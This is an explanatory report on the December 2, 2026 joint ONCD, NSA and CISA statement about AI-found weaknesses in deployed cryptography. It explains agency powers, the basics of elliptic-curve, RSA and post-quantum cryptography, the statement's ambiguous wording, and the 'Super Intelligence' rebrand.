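# The December 2, 2026 joint statement by ONCD, NSA and CISA on AI and cryptography

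## What happened on December 2, 2026, and what must a reader know to follow it?

On December 2, 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that American artificial intelligence companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on the NSA's website, the agencies named no algorithm, saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and called on industry and government to upgrade quickly. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive systems that day to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which runs on ordinary computers but should also withstand attacks by quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day,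 as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026).

### Who can order what

ONCD is a White House office led by the National Cyber Director, who is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and coordinates the work of other agencies. When Congress created the post, it specified that the law does not change any department head's authority (U.S. Code, *National Cyber Director*). *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* (DeBacker, 2021) points out that the director can therefore review other agencies' cybersecurity budgets and write response plans, but cannot make anyone follow those plans. The President may delegate some presidential authority to the office. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White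 House, 2026), which put the director and the White House budget office jointly in charge of coordinating the national move to PQC. The order gave only the budget office the job of issuing requirements to agencies.

The NSA has two conflicting missions: it gathers foreign signals intelligence, which includes breaking codes, and it protects US national security systems. Congress defined those systems, in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, as the ones that handle classified information, run weapons, command forces, or serve intelligence and other critical military work. A payroll system does not qualify merely because an army depends on it. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 12, authorizes the NSA's director to send an agency head an emergency directive to take "any lawful action"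 that protects such a system, and to set minimum requirements for its cryptography. The NSA's December 2 release (2026) "advises" operators to accelerate and cites no emergency directive, although older NSA requirements, which already point these systems toward PQC, remain in force.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a comparable role for civilian agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security holds the legal power to issue emergency directives and binding operational directives, and CISA exercises it in practice. Congress defined a binding operational directive in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014) as "a compulsory direction to an agency". Neither kind of directive applies to national security systems, to the Pentagon and intelligence systems that Congress set apart, or to a bank, hospital or power company running its own network. For those organizations, CISA can only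 publish guidance and offer help, which is also all that the June order calls for it to do on critical infrastructure.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that writes cryptographic standards for civilian government, did not sign the statement. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*, NIST develops a standard and the Secretary of Commerce can make it "compulsory and binding". No agency may waive a mandatory standard, according to NIST's *FIPS General Information*, but the standards do not apply to national security systems, and private organizations can choose whether to follow them. Many do, but companies with government contracts have less choice because the law on federal information security also covers them, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*.

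NIST has no emergency powers, but Congress required that CISA's directives to civilian agencies not conflict with NIST's standards. A lasting change in which algorithms those agencies may use depends on NIST, so the absence of its signature from the joint statement is noticeable. One plausible reason NIST didn't sign is that the statement conveyed a threat assessment, and assessing threats is the signatories' work, but this is a guess.

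NIST published a short statement late on December 3. After assessing recent research reported by Anthropic, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to accelerate their transition "aggressively". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) noted that this assurance appears to concern work Anthropic had already published, and leaves open what NIST thinks of the private disclosures behind the joint statement. He also reported that NIST had promised a new, faster schedule for retiring older algorithms.

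### Two jobs in one web connection

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server share no secret, and anyone on the network between them can copy what they send. They need a secret key to encrypt the session, and the browser needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. Public-key cryptography provides both, in each case using a pair of linked numbers. The owner keeps one number, the private key, secret, and anyone may see the other, the public key.

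The first job is key exchange. Most websites have done it with elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). For this purpose an elliptic curve is a very large finite set of points, with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The browser picks a secret random number *a*, adds G to itself *a* times, and sends the resulting point, *a*G.
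2. The server picks its own secret number *b* and sends *b*G.
3. The browser multiplies the server's point by *a*, and the server multiplies the browser's point by *b*. Both arrive at the same point, *ab*G, and turn it into a shared key.

An eavesdropper has seen G, *a*G and *b*G, but needs *a* or *b* to get to the key.

This exchange doesn't identify the server, so an impostor between the browser and the bank could run a separate exchange with each and read everything that passes. The second job, signing, prevents this. The server uses a long-term private key to compute a digital signature on a record of the exchange, and the browser checks the signature with the matching public key. The browser finds that key in the bank's certificate, a small file signed by a company that browser makers trust. By signing it, the company vouches that the key belongs to the bank.

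The two machines then switch from public-key cryptography to a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same secret key. They use this cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), to encrypt the pages and passwords.

### The hard problems underneath

RSA, the oldest public-key system still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key. Multiplying the primes takes a computer almost no time, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor a typical 2,048-bit (617-digit) product. On today's web, RSA is used mostly for signatures.

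Elliptic curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find *a* given G and *a*G. Computing *a*G is quick even when *a* is a 256-bit number, because the browser can keep doubling G (2G, 4G, 8G and so on) and reach *a*G in a few hundred additions. No such shortcut is publicly known for recovering *a* from G and *a*G.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof that no fast method exists would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers rely instead on a record of failed attempts, and they rate a system by the best known attack. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, made this point to Paoletto on the day of the announcement and added that AI might quickly find an improvement that would take human researchers years. Such a security estimate can drop suddenly, without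 any new machine, if someone finds a better method.

Such estimates are usually given in bits of security. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work.

By this measure, the common 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, had about 128 bits of security going into December 2026, and RSA with 2,048-bit keys had about 112. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years to perform 2¹²⁸ of them. At 100 bits it would need about 40,000 years, and at 80 bits about two weeks. Cryptographers would call a 128-bit system "broken" well before its security fell to 80 bits, as soon as someone found an attack that needed clearly fewer operations than its designers had promised. A discovery that breaks a system in this sense can therefore be serious without posing an immediate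 threat.

### Quantum attacks and classical attacks

Until that week, most planning for new cryptography was about a single danger, a large quantum computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let such a computer solve both factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently. The algorithm turns each problem into a search for a repeating pattern.

To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share with 15 its prime factors, 3 and 5 respectively. (Some starting numbers fail, and one then tries another.) For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could process an enormous range of exponents in superposition, then apply an operation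 that makes most outcomes cancel, leaving those that reveal the pattern's length. A similar pattern among the points of an elliptic curve reveals the secret *a*.

Longer keys would not help much, because the work Shor's algorithm requires grows only modestly with key length. RSA is protected for now by the lack of a capable machine. Paoletto reported in December 2026 that no quantum computer could yet crack 2,048-bit RSA.

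A classical attack needs only ordinary computers. If a mathematician or an AI model found a much faster way to compute discrete logarithms, anyone who learned the method and had enough computing power could use it. Shor's quantum algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves, whereas a classical advance on one curve might not affect other curves or RSA. In its December 2 release, the NSA described the companies' discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests that the two are separate. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves are probably the weakened systems. No official had confirmed that by December 4.

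Quantum computers threaten symmetric ciphers such as AES much less. These ciphers mix data over many rounds and have no known repeating pattern of the kind Shor's algorithm exploits. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, searches 2ⁿ possible keys in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. For AES with 256-bit keys, that is still about 2¹²⁸ steps, and splitting the search among many machines speeds it up only a little. But in the bank example, AES is only as safe as the exchange that produced its key, because an attacker who recovers *a* from *a*G can compute that key without attacking the cipher.

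### The replacements

NIST finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two that matter most here are ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for signatures. According to Valsorda, the NSA means these two when it writes "PQC". With ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key, the server uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the browser can unwrap the result. NIST also lists SLH-DSA, a signature standard built on a different kind of mathematics.

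The "ML" stands for module lattice, after the grids of points in many dimensions that underlie both. In a simplified version of the hard problem, someone publishes a long list of linear equations in secret unknowns, after adding a small random error to each answer. Without the errors, a computer could solve the equations quickly. With the errors and hundreds of unknowns, no published method comes close to solving them, on a quantum computer or an ordinary one. In the June order, PQC means algorithms designed to resist both kinds of computer, but that resistance isn't guaranteed. Like factoring, the lattice problem has not been proven hard, and cryptographers have had less time to attack it.

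Hybrid key exchange hedges against that uncertainty. The browser and the server run both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then combine the two resulting secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges to read the session. Large browsers and web services had adopted this well before December 2026. It adds a modest amount of data, since a public key in the common version of ML-KEM takes 1,184 bytes, against 32 for Curve25519. Switching to ML-DSA signatures is harder to justify, because the smallest takes 2,420 bytes, against 64 for one on P-256, and opening a single web page can involve several signatures.

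### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Encryption has to hold for as long as the data matters. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone records the customer's session with the bank today and keeps *a*G, *b*G and all the encrypted pages. If breaking the curve becomes practical in ten years, they can decrypt the recording then, and nothing the bank has done to its servers in the meantime can prevent it.

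The longer data must stay private, the sooner its encryption needs replacing. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, and the hospital needs five years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old method will need protection until 25 years from now. If a practical attack arrives before then, records will be vulnerable even if the hospital starts today. Persichetti made a similar point to Paoletto, expressing far more concern about financial and medical records than about a login that expires in minutes.

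It is hard to tell from public documents how much harvesting goes on. The White House described it as a risk in June, and by December the NSA was stating it as a fact, writing that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information", though its release gave no cases. The argument for moving early holds however much is happening, because anyone with access to a network can easily record traffic, and the victim cannot detect it afterward or undo it.

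To impersonate the bank, however, an attacker has to produce a valid signature while a browser is waiting for one. An attacker who works out in 2036 how to sign as the bank's 2026 server gains nothing, because the session is over and the certificate has expired. An organization therefore loses nothing by waiting to replace its signatures, as long as it does so before a working attack exists, but every month it delays replacing key exchange adds to the recordings that an attacker could later read. The June order also puts key exchange first, setting its deadline for the most important civilian systems a year before the one for signatures.

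Some signatures, however, must stay trustworthy for many years. Many devices check the signature on their firmware, or built-in software, against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. If that key belongs to an old algorithm and the device stays in service for 15 years, a forger who succeeds in year 12 can install anything on it. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls this "Trust Now, Forge Later". In its December release, the agency warned that fixing such devices may require replacing the hardware.

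A practical classical attack would also leave less time to migrate everything else, because forging signatures would no longer require a quantum computer. Valsorda still thinks key exchange should come first, but he wrote on December 2 that post-quantum authentication had gone "from a later thing to a now thing".

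## What does the joint statement say, and what does it leave out?

ONCD, the NSA and CISA titled their text *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities*, with a subtitle about the "Importance of Coordination Across Industries". Neither indicates that someone had found a weakness in deployed encryption. The agencies write about 200 words on American leadership, mathematics and past successes before reporting the discoveries in one sentence and assessing the threat in another.

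### How the statement runs

The agencies begin the version on the NSA's website with "Super Intelligence" (SI), their term for what earlier US documents called artificial intelligence. They expect it to change technology faster than anything since the Industrial Revolution. They commit the Trump administration to keeping the US in the lead and say this lead is essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure, but they don't explain why. One possible argument is that if AI will find weaknesses in encryption anyway, it is better that the first to find them are companies that will report them to Washington. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI hinted at this in a statement on December 5, in which they identified themselves as companies behind the discoveries and wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs."

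The agencies next write that the latest models from US companies can solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that this has "real implications" for cryptography. They don't explain the connection, which is that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on hard mathematical problems. They also don't mention any specific finding at this point.

The agencies report that American companies have disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". This appears under a heading about collaboration between government and industry, after three sentences on how well the two have handled cybersecurity so far. The agencies' "current assessment, in consultation with these technology companies," is that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Still, they call on industry and government to upgrade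 "expeditiously", though they set no date. The reason they give is how fast SI is developing, so they seem to be at least as worried about what future models will find as about what the companies have already found.

The agencies then cite Executive Order 14412, the June order on the national move to PQC. They write that the administration has "further accelerated this effort" as SI has advanced, but give no new deadline there. The order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving certain uses of high-value government systems to PQC, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It is unclear from the paragraph whether "further accelerated" means earlier dates.

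The agencies then say the administration is bringing together SI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for the "inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities, including by cybercriminals and our adversaries". They have just denied that the threat is immediate and widespread, but here they predict that criminals and hostile governments will get such capabilities too, without estimating when.

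The agencies also write that leading companies in sectors such as finance, energy and healthcare "have the responsibility" to provide secure services. They promise those companies more engagement and support but give no orders in these paragraphs.

The eight technology companies that endorsed the government's position that day described the joint statement in more specific terms, as guidance urging organizations to move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes their endorsement, which links to CISA's copy of the statement, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

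### What the wording commits the agencies to

The agencies probably chose their words carefully. Anthropic said the two companies and the government had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

The agencies refer to "some cryptography currently in use", so they are claiming that at least one deployed system is less secure than people had believed. This rules out a result that only affects a scheme nobody uses. The phrase could refer to an elliptic curve that protects much of the web or to an old algorithm still used in a few industrial devices. On its own, it does not rule out the post-quantum standards either, because browsers already use ML-KEM in hybrid key exchange.

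This ambiguity immediately led to differing reports. Anthropic had published papers on lattice mathematics on November 30, and Greg Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the government's push as a response to them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, a report for The Record, were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether the agencies meant that research, since the NSA had referred to several companies and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

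The word "impact" covers any loss of security, whether a curve dropped from 128 bits to 120 or to 60. It would even cover a programming error in a popular encryption library, which developers can fix with a patch. A flaw in the mathematics is worse because it affects every correct implementation, and fixing it requires changing the algorithm or at least its parameters. The agencies' paragraph on mathematics suggested this kind of flaw, and the companies confirmed it on December 5, writing that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed".

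The "current assessment" is a judgment as of December 2, not a forecast. If someone improves the attack in January and the agencies then announce a widespread threat, the December assessment could still have been correct when it was made. The assessment has no stated confidence level, though US intelligence agencies often include one. It covers only "recent SI advances", not quantum computers or a discovery that a foreign laboratory has kept secret.

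The agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies," so the people who found the weaknesses helped judge how dangerous they were. They probably know better than anyone what an attack would require. They also have a stake in how the public reacts, but it isn't obvious whether alarm would help or hurt them, because it advertises their models and also invites regulation. The agencies mention no outside cryptographers and don't say whether the NSA's own mathematicians reproduced the results, though it would be surprising if they hadn't tried.

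*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Michael Tsai's (2026) collection of early reactions, quotes a report by The Register that UK officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw "no immediate threat". This is some support from a second government, though it is unclear how much of it was an independent judgment.

### "Immediate and widespread"

Read literally, the statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, so the threat could still be one or the other. The agencies would have denied both if they had written "immediate or widespread".

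| Situation | Example | Compatible with the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and widespread | Criminals can already decrypt ordinary web sessions cheaply | No |
| Immediate, not widespread | A government with a huge computer can recover a few chosen keys now | Yes |
| Widespread, not immediate | The attack needs years of further work, after which many people could run it | Yes |
| Neither | A curve has lost some of its safety margin, but an attack is still far out of reach | Yes |

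The agencies could have used the same wording for attacks of very different severity. If an attack had reduced a curve from 128 bits of security to 100, nobody would be in danger yet. If it had reduced the curve to 80 bits, breaking it would take about a millionth of the work needed at 100 bits. A government with an enormous computer could then pick an embassy's recorded session on December 2 and be reading it before Christmas, though hardly anyone else could afford to try. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real attack.

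Valsorda suggested as one possible interpretation that the threat is immediate but not widespread. The attack would be barely practical, take time, and require money that few organizations have, but it could become widespread if someone improved it. The wording doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Officials at three agencies had to agree on it after consulting the companies, and they may have chosen "immediate and widespread" just to tell people not to panic.

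On December 5 the companies put it differently, writing that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This is more reassuring in one respect, because they deny any immediate threat to the public, not just a widespread one. But the denial covers only "the public", so a foreign ministry or a weapons manufacturer might still have reason to worry about a well-funded attacker.

Journalists simplified the assessment, making it sound more reassuring in one case and more alarming in another. The subheading of Otto's article has officials saying that "there is no immediate threat", which is stronger than what the US agencies wrote. Eric Geller (2026) began *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* with the government warning that AI was getting closer to cracking "the encryption that underpins all of modern life", but the agencies had written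 only of "some cryptography".

### What is missing

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, published the day of the announcement, Ryan Hurst (2026) drew on experience with similar migrations to point out that the agencies did not say which algorithms were affected, how much of their security margin was gone, or what an attack would cost. They also reported the discoveries without naming the companies or explaining whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

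These gaps make it harder to decide what to do. Someone running a system on P-256 or RSA couldn't tell from the statement whether that system was affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, and in a post that Tsai quotes, he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda had inferred a much narrower problem, with 256-bit curves. An organization that doesn't know what the attack costs can't judge whether to worry about criminals or only about a few governments. It also can't tell whether it may have years left to prepare unless it knows whether the attack is quantum or classical.

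By December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had filled some of the gaps. They named themselves and reported that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third laboratory could probably find them too, and the government's secrecy might not delay others for long. The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Their statement also left out the affected algorithms and the cost of an attack.

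### The NSA's "significant threat"

The NSA's own release of December 2 is much blunter than the joint statement. The agency mentions the disclosures after about 30 words and describes them, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Some early coverage made the two documents easy to confuse. Otto, for example, quoted this sentence directly after the joint statement's assessment and attributed it only to "the release".

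The two texts do not strictly conflict. "Significant" describes how serious a threat is, while "immediate and widespread" describes when it arrives and how many people it reaches. The threat the NSA described also included quantum computers, which the joint assessment of "recent SI advances" does not cover. Elsewhere in the release, the NSA tells organizations to move "before outdated systems can be exploited", which suggests it thought most exploitation was still to come. The NSA put its name to both documents on the same day, so a real contradiction would mean it disagreed with itself.

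In the release's headline, the NSA advises an "Immediate Transition", but in the first sentence it advises operators only to "immediately accelerate" the transition, which is possible, unlike completing it immediately.

According to Valsorda, the agencies wrote the joint statement for the general public, not for security engineers. He summarized its message as "no need to panic buy ammo". Schneier similarly wrote that the statement "tries to dial back any panic". The vocabulary supports their reading. The joint statement explains that people often call digital security systems "cryptographic", which engineers already know, while the NSA uses the term "hardware roots of trust" in the release without explaining it.

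But the audiences overlap. The agencies also use the joint statement to remind companies in critical sectors of their responsibilities, so they evidently wanted executives to read it. The NSA addresses the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, but also writes that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography and tells "organizations" in general what they must do.

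Differences in time horizon explain more. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people care who can read their Amazon purchases in 75 years. An attack that becomes affordable in 2050 is not an immediate threat to anyone, but it is already a significant one for the NSA, because adversaries could then read messages they are recording now, about 50 years before the NSA wants those secrets to come out.

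Hurst notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep hardware running for decades, and that the NSA addressed their suppliers too. A buyer writing a contract this winter needs to know whether a device will accept a new algorithm later. Hurst guesses that the urgency comes from AI getting better at mathematics and the government knowing how slowly it replaces its own systems. If so, the urgent language in the release is only weak evidence that the attack is severe. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, took a similar view. According to Soghoian's summary, Joyce's post called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

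This explanation reconciles the two texts, but it also shows a weakness in the public one. A hospital that must keep records private for decades has a version of the NSA's problem, but the joint threat assessment doesn't mention recorded traffic and so gives the hospital little reason to hurry. The NSA put its warning about recorded traffic in a release for operators of national security systems, which a hospital administrator would have had little reason to read. In a single statement, Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and advised "a measured approach" for most other users, Otto reported.

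## What does the statement mean by "Super Intelligence"?

In the joint statement, "Super Intelligence" just means artificial intelligence. The agencies write about "SI models", "SI developers" and "American SI companies", and replacing "SI" with "AI" would not change the meaning of any of these phrases. When they discuss mathematics, they refer only to the latest generation of these models, the "frontier" models. "Frontier" is the industry's usual term for the most capable current systems.

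Researchers use the word "superintelligence" for something much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. AI companies' definitions vary, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove is superhuman at part of mathematics, but to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, it would also have to outdo the best doctors, engineers and negotiators.

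A reader who knows only the older sense could misread the warning as saying that American companies have built a machine smarter than any person and used it against the world's encryption. That reader could also take the agencies' forecast of "inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities", including by criminals, to mean that gangs will own such machines. If "SI" is read as "AI", the forecast is fairly ordinary, since criminals already use AI.

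The companies had made their discoveries with models that already existed, so the warning already applies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away might miss this, read the whole statement as a warning about the distant future, and put off upgrading. This is probably the more harmful of the two misreadings, because data that an organization sends under weak encryption in the meantime stays exposed.

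### How the term entered government

The term came from President Trump. On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). Shortly afterward, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that this was "an existing term of art".

The president had just promised to encourage "super intelligence", meaning AI in general, when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on September 23 that progressives in Congress wanted to ban "superintelligence", meaning one type of AI.

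Trump objected to the name "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the copy he posted online, according to Stanciuc.

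In the order, Trump told executive agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The old term remains in existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. Trump defined the new term using Congress's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. Both spam filters and models that prove theorems meet that definition.

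The order's text can still confuse readers because Trump justified the name by what the newest systems can do, but the definition sets no minimum level of ability. He wrote that the systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era". Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition. That deadline was November 28, four days before the joint statement. Giella was still quoting the September definition on December 6.

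ONCD, the NSA and CISA are executive agencies, so the order applies to them. They are supposed to write "SI" even in a notice about spam filters, so their use of the term on December 2 is not evidence of how capable they think the models are.

On October 4, Trump used the new name in the title of a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its members also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In his announcement, Trump wrote that many people consider super intelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The joint statement opens with a similar but slightly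 more modest comparison.

The NSA changed its vocabulary that autumn. The website menu beside an NSA press release of October 1, two days after the order, listed an "Artificial Intelligence Security Center". By December 2, that entry had become "Super Intelligence Security Center".

Other parts of the government were less consistent. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times further down the page. The web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the change had a menu link titled "Lead the World in AI".

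Some politicians outside the executive branch refused to adopt the new terminology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that have reached or are close to the "high bar of super intelligence". A California hospital may therefore get state rules about AI and a federal warning about SI that refer to the same software. Wiley warns of a similar mismatch with international standards and companies' compliance programs.

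### What the models had proved

The agencies credit frontier models with solving "previously unsolved problems" in mathematics. They give no examples, but the claim is true. AI companies had published at least three such results in the six weeks before the statement.

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by an AI about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The AI proved that they do for the version that contains only the force carriers. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November, according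 to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two similar formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The AI proofs show that none exists, and that the number of additions and multiplications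 needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width.

OpenAI's result includes a faster method for matrix multiplication, the standard way of combining two square tables of numbers. The schoolbook procedure takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* tables. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger tables can be split into smaller ones, so the saving compounds, and the exponent falls from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowers it to 2.25, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

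The models built on earlier human work. Five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues (2026) also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof builds on. This affects who deserves credit but hardly matters for security, because an attacker's model could build on published research too.

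### From theorems to ciphers

None of these proofs breaks a cipher. The Yang–Mills proof establishes that a mathematical object exists and gives no procedure for computing a key. The proof that VP ≠ VNP rules out a shortcut for computing the permanent, whereas a codebreaker needs a shortcut to exist, and neither RSA nor elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the permanent. It also does not show that those systems are secure, because it does not prove that factoring or discrete logarithms are hard.

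Matrix multiplication is more closely related to codebreaking, but a faster method would help little. The best published method for factoring large numbers ends by solving a huge system of equations. Nearly all the numbers in that system are zeros, and codebreakers use special techniques that exploit the zeros instead of multiplying full tables. Even for two full tables a million numbers wide, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 makes the multiplication only about five times faster, ignoring overheads. If the whole attack became five times faster, a key would lose between two and three bits of security, out of about 112 for 2,048-bit RSA. The best published attack on ordinary elliptic curves takes long random walks among the points until two walks meet, and doesn't multiply matrices.

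The agencies see a less direct connection. Decades of failed attacks on RSA and elliptic curves could mean that no fast attack exists, or only that nobody has been clever enough to find one. When AI models solve other problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, the second explanation becomes more plausible for the problems that remain.

Human mathematicians have already proved confident estimates wrong. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and one of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, using faster computers and much better methods. AI might now supply further improvements in method. The nearest recent parallel is the matrix result, in which an AI found a faster procedure for a basic calculation that people had been trying to speed up since 1969.

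Codebreaking also suits AI because answers are easy to check. To test a possible faster way of recovering the secret number *a* from the points G and *a*G, a model can try it on a tiny curve, multiply G by the answer and see whether the result is *a*G. It can discard thousands of bad ideas this way without a mathematician reading any of them. A method that works on a tiny curve may not work at full size, but timing it on a series of larger curves gives a good indication of whether it will.

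The argument has limits, because no amount of intelligence will find a fast method if none exists. Many researchers had expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to be 2, but the November proof showed that it is at least 2.25. Breaking elliptic curves may likewise require nearly as much work as the best known attack. The published results are also a biased sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list their failures. Nobody can estimate from three successes how likely the next attempt on RSA is to succeed.

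The public mathematics alone would therefore have justified only a general call for caution. The agencies relied on the companies' private disclosures for the claim that some deployed cryptography is already weaker than people believed. The general argument matters more for future models, and it extends to the post-quantum replacements, because their security is also unproven. It is as much a reason to build systems whose owners can quickly change algorithms again as to leave RSA and elliptic curves.

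## What were the discoveries, and which encryption do they affect?

By December 6, 2026, neither the US agencies nor the AI companies had named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected, and a newspaper, citing unnamed sources, had reported the same of 2,048-bit RSA. The remaining evidence, most of it indirect, points to 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Curve25519. AI companies had also published several codebreaking results earlier in the year, which were easy to confuse with the secret discoveries.

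### What was public before the rumors

In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on the signature scheme HAWK, and the other was on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

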